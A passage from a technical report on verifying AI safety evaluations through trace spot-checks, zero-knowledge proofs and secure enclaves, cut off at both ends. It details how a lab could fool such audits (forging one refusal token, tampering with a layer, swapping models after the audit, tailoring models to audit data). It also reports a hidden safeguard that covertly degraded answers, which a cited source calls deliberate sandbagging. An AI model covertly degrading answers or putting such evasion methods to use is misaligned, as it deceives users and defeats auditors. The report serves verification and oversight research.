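The auditor can do better by opening only the answers that favour the lab. A lab that wants to look safe has no reason to turn a refusal into a dangerous answer, so the auditor can skip the 20 questions that the model didn't refuse. Skipping so few hardly changes the odds, but this method helps a lot when few answers favour the lab. Suppose the test measures knowledge of dangerous biology, and the lab reports 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. A lab hiding its model's knowledge would have turned right answers into wrong ones, so the auditor can open all 50 wrong answers and be sure of finding any forgery.

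A 10% chance of exposure may also be enough to deter a covert lab, but only if the lab would lose at least nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from the forged answer.

### A few layers of a few answers

Opening a whole answer means checking every layer of the model for every token. The auditor can cover more answers with the same effort by checking only some layers of each answer it samples. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a marketplace for training data, where a model's owner wants to know how useful a dataset would be before paying for it. The paper calls its audit cut-and-choose, although the audit contains no garbled circuits.

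The model's owner commits to the weights of each layer, runs the model on all N inputs, and publishes one Merkle root per layer covering that layer's outputs on those inputs. The verifier draws m inputs at random and then s of the L layers for each one. For each layer drawn, the owner proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights turn the layer's committed input into its committed output.

Wong and colleagues assume that the owner falsifies a fraction ρ of the inputs, because changing a single one would barely affect the dataset's overall score. They show that the verifier detects this with a probability of at least

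Σ [C(ρN, k) × C(N − ρN, m − k) / C(N, m)] × [1 − (1 − s/L)^k],

where the sum runs over k, the number of falsified inputs in the sample. The first bracket is the probability of drawing exactly k of them, and the second is the probability that the layers drawn expose at least one.

The ratio s/L comes from the cheat that is hardest to find, where the owner uses a wrong weight in one layer and computes everything after it honestly, so only that layer's check fails. If the owner instead changes a number between two layers, two checks fail, one on the layer that should have produced the number and one on the layer that uses it.

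In the paper's example, the owner falsifies 10 of 100 inputs on a model with 10 layers. A verifier who checks 6 layers on each of 25 inputs catches this more than 80% of the time while checking 15% of the computation. If only one input is falsified, the chance of catching it is (m/N) × (s/L), where the verifier checks s of L layers on m of N inputs. An auditor who checked 6 of 10 layers on 50 of the 500 example questions would find a single forged answer only 6% of the time.

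A lab can change a model's answer by tampering with one layer. For example, adding a suitable vector to the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) there can make the model refuse a question it would otherwise answer, even if the lab computes all the later layers honestly. The auditor should therefore draw a new set of layers to check for each question, as Wong and colleagues do. If the auditor checked the same 6 layers for every question, a lab that tampered with the same layer in every answer would go undetected 40% of the time, however many answers the auditor opened.

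Lim and Yong tried layer sampling on a much larger model, Llama-2-70B, which they cut into 163 chunks. They always prove the first and last chunks, so that a lab can't simply attach a false answer to an honest run. They then draw three of the other 161 at random, which finds a single false chunk 1.9% of the time. Drawing 20 chunks would find one false chunk 12% of the time and at least one of eight 66% of the time. By their count, 160 independent audits of the same false chunk, drawing three each time, would give a 95% chance of finding it.

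In many full zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier also checks only a few random places, but it catches a single false step almost every time. This works because the prover first encodes the trace with an error-correcting code, which spreads each false step over a large share of the encoded values. Lim and Yong sample the trace without such a code, so a single false chunk is still only one of 161 chunks.

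*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) states the resulting gap as a threshold. The system samples blocks of the computation in proportion to how much work each takes. By default, its guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are false, and Song accepts that a provider could stay just below that on every response. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a lab could stay below the threshold while replacing almost 100 tokens of a 1,000-token answer, enough for a refusal.

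The system needs this many samples because it works without a live auditor. Song allows for a provider making 2^64 attempts at a lucky draw. He therefore takes 105 samples in each of three groups at the default threshold, which leaves a provider at that threshold a 2^-105 chance per attempt. An auditor who supplied the randomness after the commitment could use far fewer samples.

### One path from the answer back to the question

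Anchuri and colleagues check single neurons instead of layers. The most obvious spot check is to open one random neuron with its inputs and weights and recompute its output.

They found that checking random neurons doesn't work well. When they ran two different models on the same input, the differences usually appeared only in the late layers, so a check on a random early neuron would probably pass even if the answer came from the wrong model.

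A lab can also make an isolated neuron look right by changing its inputs. Suppose a neuron has inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and −1, so its output is 1, but the lab wants 4. If the lab changes the first input to 4.5, the sum becomes 2 × 4.5 − 5 = 4 and the neuron passes. But that input is the output of a neuron in the previous layer, and 4.5 is wrong for that neuron unless the lab changes its inputs too. The same problem repeats in each earlier layer, back to the question, which the lab can't change.

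The random-path test follows that chain backward. The auditor picks one of the model's output numbers at random and checks the neuron that produced it. The auditor then picks one of that neuron's inputs at random, checks the neuron that produced it, and continues until the path reaches the question. Each path passes through every layer, so the test always checks some neurons in the late layers.

Anchuri and colleagues first tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs. Both were at least 95% accurate, but their internal values differed on all 176,100 random paths, by an average of at least 0.07 per path. They then compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it came from. The two models' weights differ by only about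 5%, but the gap between their internal values grew from about 0.01 in the first block of layers to 0.27 in the last.

They also tried to forge traces. In one attack on Llama-2-7B, they started from the desired output and used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to search for internal values that would produce it. On about 3.5 million paths, the forged values were never closer than 0.37 to the real ones. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely tokens in the output and adjusted the internal values to match. The smallest gap in that attack was 0.03.

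These results are weaker evidence than they look because the gap is measured between the forged trace and the honest one, which an auditor never sees. The auditor can only check whether each layer of the forged trace follows from the layer before. If the lab tampers with one layer and computes the rest honestly, the values in every later layer may differ from the real ones, but those layers will still pass the checks. Anchuri and colleagues restrict their formal guarantee to a lab that runs some other model and commits to that model's real trace. They leave protection against arbitrary forgeries in language models as an open problem.

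They also point out a limit of any test with a single path. A lab that changes one neuron in a layer of N neurons escapes detection unless the path goes through that neuron, which happens with probability 1/N. In Llama-2-7B, N is at least 4,096, so the auditor would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of hitting one changed neuron. At 3.4 megabytes per path, those paths would take up 42 gigabytes, about three times the size of the model.

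For each path, the lab also has to reveal all the weights that lead into each neuron on it. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that the weights make up about half of the data. At that rate, opening one path for each of 500 questions could reveal about a tenth of Llama-2-7B. They suggest hiding the opened values with zero-knowledge proofs but leave this to future work.

The test is much faster than a full zero-knowledge proof, though. Committing to the trace and opening a path takes milliseconds, while proving the same model with an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on the paper's test machine. The test could be useful where the weights are already public and a provider might quietly serve a cheaper model instead.

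### Random requests and noisy arithmetic

Graphics chips round differently from run to run, so an honest lab may be unable to reproduce its own trace exactly. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) presents a check that tolerates this noise. It is for customers who suspect a provider of saving money by using a smaller or less precise model than it advertises.

The provider commits to a full-precision version of its model. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the logits, the scores the model used to choose each token. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, waits for an answer, then reveals its identity and demands a proof. The provider must then run the full-precision model on the same request and prove how far the resulting logits are from the committed ones.

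A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and the two models' texts would then differ from there on. Guo and colleagues therefore run the full-precision model on the tokens the provider sent. At each token, they convert both models' logits to probabilities and measure what share of the probability the two models assign differently. An answer fails if this share exceeds a set limit at too many tokens.

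| | Honest 16-bit run | 8-bit version | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B: tokens that differ by more than 0.1 | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| LLaMA3-70B: answers caught | – | 5–10% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B: tokens that differ by more than 0.1 | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B: answers caught | – | 1–4% | 96–97% |

They set the limits so that fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers should fail. They tested only a few thousand answers, too few to measure such a low rate directly, so they estimated it by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results.

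The low detection rates are enough because a provider has to cheat often to save much money. If it cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the false answers, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 audits a day, allowing up to three failures. On their cautious assumptions, this catches a cheating provider on at least 30% of days, so its chance of going undetected for a month is about 1 in 44,000.

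The provider stores about a kilobyte per token and loses at most 1% of its throughput. In the prototype, a secure enclave on an ordinary processor runs the full-precision model and certifies the result. This takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original run on graphics chips, but a provider with billions of requests a day could easily check a few thousand of them this way.

An evaluation run differs from this setting because the lab knows which requests belong to the audit. The check can still detect a wrong model. Suppose a lab committed to a 16-bit model but ran all 500 questions on an 8-bit version. If each opened answer had a 1.3% chance of revealing the substitution, the lowest rate in the experiments, opening 50 answers would detect it 48% of the time, and opening all 500 would detect it 99.9% of the time.

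The check is much less useful if the lab's aim is to get a safer answer rather than to save computing time. Such a lab could forge the logits for a single token, so that an answer begins with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". The full-precision model then has to continue from "Sorry", and it will probably refuse as well, so the rest of the logits will agree. One forged token is 0.1% of a 1,000-token answer, and in honest runs of Qwen3-32B, 0.17% of tokens were that far off. Guo and colleagues prove that a provider gains nothing by forging its logits, but they assume that it is trying to save computing time. A lab that wants to pass a safety test would be willing to run the full computation.

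### Proving an opened piece without showing it

Check circuits contain no weights, but a trace comes from the real run, so revealing any piece of it exposes activations and usually weights. The lab can avoid this by giving a zero-knowledge proof. For one layer, the lab proves that it knows weights matching the published commitment, and input and output values matching the trace commitment, for which the layer turns that input into that output. Beyond what it already knew about the architecture, the auditor learns only that such numbers exist and where in the trace they belong.

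These proofs are far more expensive than simply opening the numbers:

- In *PrivaDE*, the largest model had 1.7 million weights. Proving half the layers in its final part, on 30 of 50 pictures, took 13 minutes.
- Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of a language model separately and hides both weights and activations. A small layer, 128 numbers wide, took 94 seconds on a processor. Wang projects 68 seconds on a graphics chip for a layer as wide as GPT-2's, which has 768.
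- Lim and Yong needed 21 minutes to prove five of the 163 chunks of Llama-2-70B, on a machine with two terabytes of memory. Their proofs don't hide the weights, and adding that would cost more.

Hiding the questions from the lab as well would be harder. *PrivaDE* does this by running the first layers of the model in a secure two-party computation. For a network with fewer than 4,000 weights in total, that step alone required exchanging about 400 gigabytes. The method also reveals the middle layers' weights to the data owner, which a frontier lab would refuse to allow.

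Sampling also reduces proving time by less than it reduces the amount proved. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Lim and Yong proved 7 of 47 chunks, or 15%, in 22% of the time that all 47 took. The proving time in their system depends mostly on the number of weights and hardly at all on the number of tokens, so opening 50 questions might take nearly as long as opening all 500. They therefore pack twelve requests into one proof, which takes 6.5 times less work than twelve separate proofs. But all the requests in a pack share one draw of chunks, so a lab that tampers with the same chunk in every answer escapes detection across the whole pack if that draw misses the chunk.

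Proving all the multiplications in the example audit with QuickSilver would cost about $21,000, so proving 50 of the 500 answers would cost about $2,100. The auditor would save about $19,000, but its chance of finding a single forged answer would fall from near certainty to 10%. The full proof is clearly worth the extra money for a safety test that a lab runs a few times a year. Sampling makes more sense for checking a model in daily use, where nobody could afford to prove every answer.

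## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves for the same audit

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed that a developer publish each test score with a zkSNARK. The developer runs a model with secret weights on public test data and proves that the committed weights produced the outputs. Customers can later check that an answer came from the same weights.

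For a long time, provers were too slow for large models. The open-source system VerInf took 14.3 hours on a small desktop machine to prove one pass of 1,000 tokens through Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The proof filled 93.6 gigabytes and took another 17.7 hours to check, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). At that speed, proving the answers to the 500 questions in the example audit would take about ten months.

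In November 2026 it became practical to prove inference for a model the size of the one in the example audit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at several universities and companies. The published timings are for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion per token, like the model in the example audit, so they apply almost directly.

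### Committing once and proving afterwards

FlashProve encrypts nothing while the model runs. The lab works through four steps:

1. It encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. For Maverick this takes about 39 minutes, and the lab does it once.
2. It runs the model on its own machines and returns the answers.
3. It goes through each question and answer again in integer arithmetic, recording every matrix multiplication, rounding and non-linear step.
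4. It turns this record into a proof, which the auditor checks against the commitment, the question and the answer.

The encoding in the first step is a Reed-Solomon code, which makes small changes easy to find. For example, the numbers 3 and 1 are encoded as the values of the line 3 + x at x = 0 to 7, which are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. If a cheating lab changes the second number to 2, the line becomes 3 + 2x, with values 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17. Only the first value is the same, so a check at one random position finds the change seven times out of eight. Longer lists work the same way with polynomials of higher degree.

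Every check reveals a few encoded values, and enough of them would let someone solve for the weights. The lab therefore mixes random numbers into the encoding, but these protect the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch. The example audit needs 21 batches.

Each mixture-of-experts layer in Maverick has 128 experts and sends each token to one of them, plus a shared expert that every token uses. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, because the lab sees the questions and knows which experts each token uses. A garbled circuit has to hide this from the lab. The proof still shows the auditor that the router chose correctly, without revealing the choice.

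The prover needs one H100 graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. It keeps the weights in ordinary memory and loads them onto the chip a few layers at a time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, lists the main results:

- The prover gets through about 110 tokens a second.
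- Each proof is 18.78 megabytes.
- The auditor needs 17 seconds to check a proof on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run, or 94 times at the heaviest load in the tests.

Batching accounts for much of the speed. Proving one request takes 58 seconds, while proving 24 together takes 223 seconds, or about nine seconds each. Larger batches help only a little. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, a size the project's documentation describes as unreliable on an 80-gigabyte chip.

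### Which tokens a proof covers

Most of the 110 tokens a second are context. By default, each proof takes a text of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that the next token is the one the committed model scores highest. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds.

If each of the 500 answers had 600 tokens, checking every token this way would take 300,000 proofs, or 32 days on one H100. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored answer in a single proof, but by a looser rule than "highest score". 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time and covered 39.1 answer tokens a second. That is about 360 answer tokens per request, so the rate would be higher for longer answers.

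With the optional mode, the example audit takes 21 batches of 223 seconds, or 1.3 hours. The 39-minute commitment brings the total to about two hours. If an H100 and its host machine rent for $5 an hour, the lab pays about $10. The earlier estimate with QuickSilver was $21,000 for the multiplications alone.

The auditor downloads 9.4 gigabytes of proofs. Checking them one after another on 24 threads takes 2.4 hours. One thread checks a proof nearly as fast as 24 do, so checking 24 proofs at once, one per thread, would take about seven minutes in total on a machine with enough memory.

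The looser rule matters more in a safety test than in most uses because the first few tokens largely decide whether an answer is a refusal. Where the rule allows more than one token, a lab could pick "Sorry" over "Sure". An auditor could ask for default proofs of the first ten tokens of each answer, provided the lab generated the answers with the integer model. That would add 5,000 proofs and about 13 hours.

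One more default proof per question, showing that the model outputs the stop token right after the answer, would prevent the lab from cutting answers short. With all of these proofs, the audit would take about 16 hours and cost about $80.

Three of the four claims then hold for this run. The proof shows that the agreed function, within the looser rule, produced the answers from the committed weights and from questions the auditor knows. The auditor can calculate the score itself.

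### What FlashProve can't yet run

The limit of 1,024 tokens covers the question and the answer together. The example audit just fits, but many safety tests don't. A model that reasons before answering can easily use more than that on a single question, and an agent that searches for software flaws may use far more. 孙 recounts Anthropic's suggestion of a proof that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of code and found none. With the present limit, the model would have to split that search into about a thousand pieces.

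FlashProve also can't check random sampling, so the lab has to use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. If a model refuses a dangerous request nine times out of ten when customers use it, its greedy answer will probably be a refusal. Repeating the test would then give the same refusal every time, and the auditor would miss the one time in ten that the model complies.

The architecture is public, as with garbled circuits. The proof covers an integer version of the model, which sometimes picks a different token from the original.

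Both sides also depend on the software. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

The prover has not been formally verified. An auditor can tolerate this because a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer. The lab faces more risk, since the prover adds the randomness that hides the weights, and a mistake there could leak them.

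### Sable: whole answers from smaller models

Solberg's *Sable*, also from November 2026, proves more about each answer. One proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and, if the model samples at random, the use of an agreed seed. It handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

Sable checks matrix multiplications with a method called sumcheck, which cryptographers have used since the early 1990s. Take a neuron with weights 3 and 5 and inputs 2 and 4, whose output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The verifier could redo the sum, but for a large model that means redoing everything. Instead, the two sides turn each pair of numbers into a line:

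- The weights become 3 + 2t, which is 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1.
- The inputs become 2 + 2t, which is 2 at t = 0 and 4 at t = 1.

The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, 6 + 10t + 4t². The verifier adds the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 and gets 6 + 20 = 26, as expected. It then picks a random t, say 10, and checks that the polynomial's value, 506, matches the product of the lines, 23 × 22 = 506.

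A prover who claimed 27 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 11t + 4t². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, but its value at t = 10 is 516. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, and Sable draws t from about 2^124 possible values, so a false claim almost never passes.

With longer lists, each round halves the number of terms, so 8,192 products take 13 rounds. At the end the verifier needs only one value from the weights, which the commitment supplies, and one from the inputs. The input value becomes a claim about the previous layer, and the checks continue backwards until they reach the question.

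One sumcheck can cover a whole matrix product, so multiplication is a small part of the work in a zero-knowledge proof, whereas it is nearly all of the work in a garbled circuit. Most of the work in Sable goes to rounding, softmax and other steps that it checks against tables of permitted values.

To check that the values 2, 2 and 5 all come from a table containing 2, 5 and 7, the prover commits to how often each entry occurs: twice, once and never. The verifier then draws a random Z and compares two sums:

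1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 0/(Z − 7).

At Z = 10 both sides are 0.45. If the prover had used a 6, the two sides would be equal for at most a few values of Z, whatever counts were fixed in advance.

Sable does arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, so this check would miss a false value that occurred exactly that many times, because its occurrences would add up to zero. A proof for 16,384 tokens makes about 720 billion table lookups, enough for this to happen. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, about 1.1 billion, and checks each group separately.

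On one server graphics card, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with 32.5 billion weights. The proving took 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost 6.4 cents at rental prices. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds.

Sable is less efficient on mixtures of experts. At the rates Solberg measured on a small one, the example audit would take 8 to 15 hours, though nobody has tried Sable on a model with 400 billion weights.

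A lab with secret weights couldn't use Sable, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs anyone who had kept them could recover the whole model. By the same formula, one proof for each of the 500 questions would supply about 3.6% of the equations needed to recover it. Solberg intends the present version for open-weight models and plans to add a layer that hides the weights.

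*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every generated token. It proves 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, both much smaller models than Maverick, and up to 1,855 tokens a minute when many machines share the work. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

### Proving what the graphics chip computed

FlashProve and Sable both prove integer arithmetic, so an honest lab that answers questions with the usual floating-point model may be unable to produce a proof when the integer version would have chosen a different token.

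Song points out that such failures also leak information. Whether the two versions agree depends on numbers inside the model, so someone who sees enough failed proofs can learn something about those numbers.

FlashProve-Next, Song's system, avoids the integer model by accepting rounding errors. It computes the exact result of an operation from the chip's recorded inputs and checks that the chip's result lies within a fixed error bound. Each check starts from the chip's recorded numbers, so errors don't build up from one check to the next. In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. FlashProve-Next also aims to hide the number of layers, their width and the experts, which FlashProve reveals. But it checks only a sample of the operations, so small changes to an answer can go undetected.

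In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang proposed proving the chip's arithmetic during training. The lab would commit in advance to a secret description of the training run, then commit to intermediate results as it trained. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that can prove it ran a given program correctly, would have special routines for the 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point formats that chips use.

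The lab would produce one proof for the starting weights, more for intermediate steps, and others showing that the run followed agreed rules throughout. For an evaluation, these proofs could tie the committed weights to a known training run, which none of the four claims does.

Peigné and colleagues expect a working demonstration in about 36 months, with training slowed by less than 10%, and list thirteen problems to solve first. They estimate that designing special chips for this would take six to ten years.

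### Why the lab has to see the questions

A zkSNARK can hide the audit questions from the public but not from the lab. The lab could publish a proof about a commitment to the questions, and a regulator could check it without reading them. But to produce the proof, the lab has to know every number in the computation, including the tokens of the questions. The auditor can't produce the proof instead, because that would also require knowing the weights.

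The two sides could in principle build the proof together, each contributing its own secret. But they would first have to run the model on inputs that neither could see in full, which takes a lot of computation and is the problem that garbled circuits address.

With a $10 zero-knowledge proof available, garbled circuits are useful only when the audit questions must stay secret, and even then secure enclaves are an alternative.

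### An audit inside an enclave

In an enclave audit, the test runs on the model inside protected hardware that neither the auditor nor the lab can look into. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, call this a verifiable clean room. The auditor supplies the questions and the test code, the lab supplies the weights and the software that runs the model, and only the agreed results come out.

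Each side first has to make sure that the enclave contains the right program. Attestation does this:

1. The two sides agree on the program and compute its hash.
2. The machine loads the program into the enclave, and the chip computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.
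5. If they match, the lab sends its weights and the auditor its questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

The program can then check the four claims directly. It hashes the weights and compares the result with the published commitment, which takes under seven minutes for 400 gigabytes at one gigabyte a second. In a garbled circuit, the same check needs 4.5 petabytes of data for each copy. The program confirms the questions the same way, runs the model, and computes the score. It can use random sampling, long texts and ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and a second AI model can grade the answers without anyone reading them.

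An enclave doesn't settle the dispute over architecture. If the lab keeps its software secret, as Google did with some of its code in the August pilot, the auditor can confirm which program ran but not what it does. The secret part might contain a rule for refusing risky questions.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, proposes a design that lets auditors do more than read a model's answers. They can record the model's activations, change them during a run, see which experts it uses, and compute how its output depends on each part of the input. Because recorded activations could reveal a lot about the weights, the design also restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

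Pour Demain tried this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations out of each layer. Pour Demain's partner was Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform and employs McCann-Sayles and Verma.

They put the slowdown at 33% to 38% with the tool attached. Their detailed results give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the higher figure seems to come from another model, which also supplied the times in this table:

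| Setup | Without enclave protection | With protection | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Instructions sent one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| The same, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The graphics chip calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave. The delay comes from its link to the main processor, because everything that crosses it has to be encrypted. In an ordinary run, the software records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted link.

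The percentages understate the total slowdown. Turning off the replay and attaching the tool made the run 3.5 times slower even without the protection, and the complete setup was almost five times slower than an ordinary unprotected run. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the lost speed by turning off the replay only for the layers that the auditor wants to examine.

The example audit should cost very little even at a fifth of the normal speed. FlashProve's ratio of 72 implies that an H100 needs about 65 seconds to read 500,000 tokens in an ordinary run, though writing the answers one token at a time takes longer.

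### Trust in the hardware

An enclave's guarantee depends on the company that made the chip. Song says both sides have to trust the manufacturer's signing keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example. Attestation also works only on certain graphics chips. According to Song, it doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

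Researchers have also published physical attacks in which someone with access to a machine taps its memory and extracts secrets, including the keys that sign attestations.

It therefore matters who holds the machine. If the lab has it, a successful attack could let the lab read the test or sign a false statement about which program ran. If the auditor has it, an attack could leak the lab's weights, and the lab can't take them back. A neutral data centre protects both sides better, as long as they trust its staff.

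The lab could also run the FlashProve prover inside an enclave on its own premises, so its weights would never leave the building. The enclave would hide the questions from the lab, and the proof would show that the answers were computed correctly. A lab that broke into the enclave would learn the questions but still couldn't fake a score. FlashProve's limits on length and sampling would still apply, and proving would take longer inside the enclave, but the result would no longer depend on the chip maker's honesty.

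For the example audit, the three methods compare as follows:

| | Garbled circuits, 40 copies | zkSNARK (FlashProve) | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret from the auditor | Secret from the auditor and the public | Secret from the auditor |
| Questions | Secret from the lab | Known to the lab | Secret from the lab |
| Architecture | Known to the auditor | Known to the auditor | Can stay secret, but the auditor then can't inspect the lab's code |
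| What both sides must trust | Cryptography and their own software | Cryptography and their own software | The chip maker, and whoever has the machine |
| Model that the audit checks | An integer version | An integer version, with greedy decoding and up to 1,024 tokens | The model as the lab runs it |
| Cost | About $16 billion | About $10, or $80 with stricter checks | An ordinary run plus about 7%, or about five times an ordinary run with activations recorded |

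## What a passed check leaves unverified

A perfect check, whether by garbled circuit, zero-knowledge proof or enclave, would establish that the committed weights W turned the questions x into the answers y. Customers and governments want to know how the product will behave next month, on questions nobody has asked yet, and a correctly run test is only part of the evidence for that.

### The weights that customers use

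A lab can commit to a cautious model, pass the audit with it, and serve its customers a different one. When the audit is about discrimination, researchers call this fairwashing. For example, a bank could submit a model that treats men and women alike, then use one that doesn't to decide real loan applications. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the model the bank committed to.

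Such a swap is hard to notice from outside. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the available detection methods on swaps they staged. In most of their tests the substitute was the same model with its weights rounded to 8 bits, which saves the provider memory.

- They trained classifiers to tell the two versions' texts apart. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than tossing a coin, although the same kind of classifier tells unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.
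- Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family name, and a one-line hidden instruction can make it give another model's name.
- A statistical comparison of many answers could detect some swaps in large models. When the provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is also its rate of false alarms.
- On the MMLU test, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its rounded version 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

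The best software method compares log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each token, with those from a genuine copy of the model. An auditor of a secret model has no such copy, and the provider can stop publishing the scores.

The commitment allows a better check, in which the auditor poses as an ordinary customer, collects signed answers, and then demands proofs that W produced a random few of them. If the lab uses other weights for 1% of requests, 300 such demands have a 95% chance of exposing it. FlashProve takes 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run, so proving one request in 10,000 would add only 0.7% to the lab's GPU time. But the lab would have to serve customers the same integer model that the proofs cover. The lab could instead serve every request from an enclave. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small model and lost less than 3% of throughput at 64 simultaneous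 requests.

### Classifiers and routers around the model

The weights alone don't determine what customers get. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable has extra classifiers that look for risky requests. One commitment could therefore cover both. On tests of writing software exploits, Mythos scores far higher than Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect such requests and pass them to that model. An audit of the shared weights would describe Mythos accurately but greatly overstate what a Fable user can do.

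Those classifiers make the product safer, and users can see when they act. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, discusses another safeguard, which would secretly give users worse answers if a classifier flagged them as using Fable to develop frontier language models. Forethought calls this deliberate sandbagging and argues that it plausibly went against Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave.

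The safeguards section of Anthropic's current document no longer describes that safeguard. The company replaced it, according to a changelog entry of 11 June, though the discussion of model welfare still refers to the first version. The programmer Simon Willison copied the original passage on 10 June, and his copy matches Forethought's account (Willison, 2026). It lists the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" and includes an estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Forethought slightly simplifies the replacement. Anthropic's apps now visibly send a flagged request to an Opus model, but the API blocks it by default and returns a reason.

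An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to a company statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because people can probe visible ones, so visible ones take longer to make robust.

Each of the three methods changes a different part of y = f(W, x). Modifying the prompt changes x, adding a steering vector to the model's activations changes f, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes W by adding a small set of extra weights. A proof for an affected answer would fail, but the auditor would have to request a proof for one of those answers. If 0.03% of traffic is affected, 500 random requests have a 14% chance of including at least one affected answer, and the auditor would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance. Forethought points out that a company could aim such changes at one political party or even one person, which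 would make affected answers even rarer.

To close this gap, the two sides have to define f as the whole deployed system. The lab would commit to the classifiers, the router, the hidden instructions and any extra weights along with W, and the random demands for proof would cover all of them. The lab would need a new commitment each time it changed a classifier, which may be often, since Anthropic said at launch that it would keep refining Fable's classifiers. FlashProve proves the output of a single model, so for now an enclave is a more practical place to check a complete system.

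Forethought suggests starting without cryptography. Companies could promise not to use hidden interventions and publish a "system spec" that describes the whole product, not just the model. Employees could then report violations. Forethought considers such pledges rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to follow.

### Questions that the lab knows before it commits

A lab may deploy exactly the model it committed to and still have an audit score that does not predict how the model will do on other questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied protocols in which a company proves in zero knowledge that its secret model is accurate, fair or protective of privacy. They found no fault in the cryptography. The weakness is an assumption, unstated in most of these protocols, that a model which passes on the audit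 data will behave the same way on new data of the same kind. A company that sees the audit data before it commits to a model can build one that violates this assumption.

Their example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It uses a decision tree, a model that sorts each claim with a series of questions such as "is the amount above $3,000?" The insurer forges its training data:

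1. It takes every claim in the audit data, with the correct decision.
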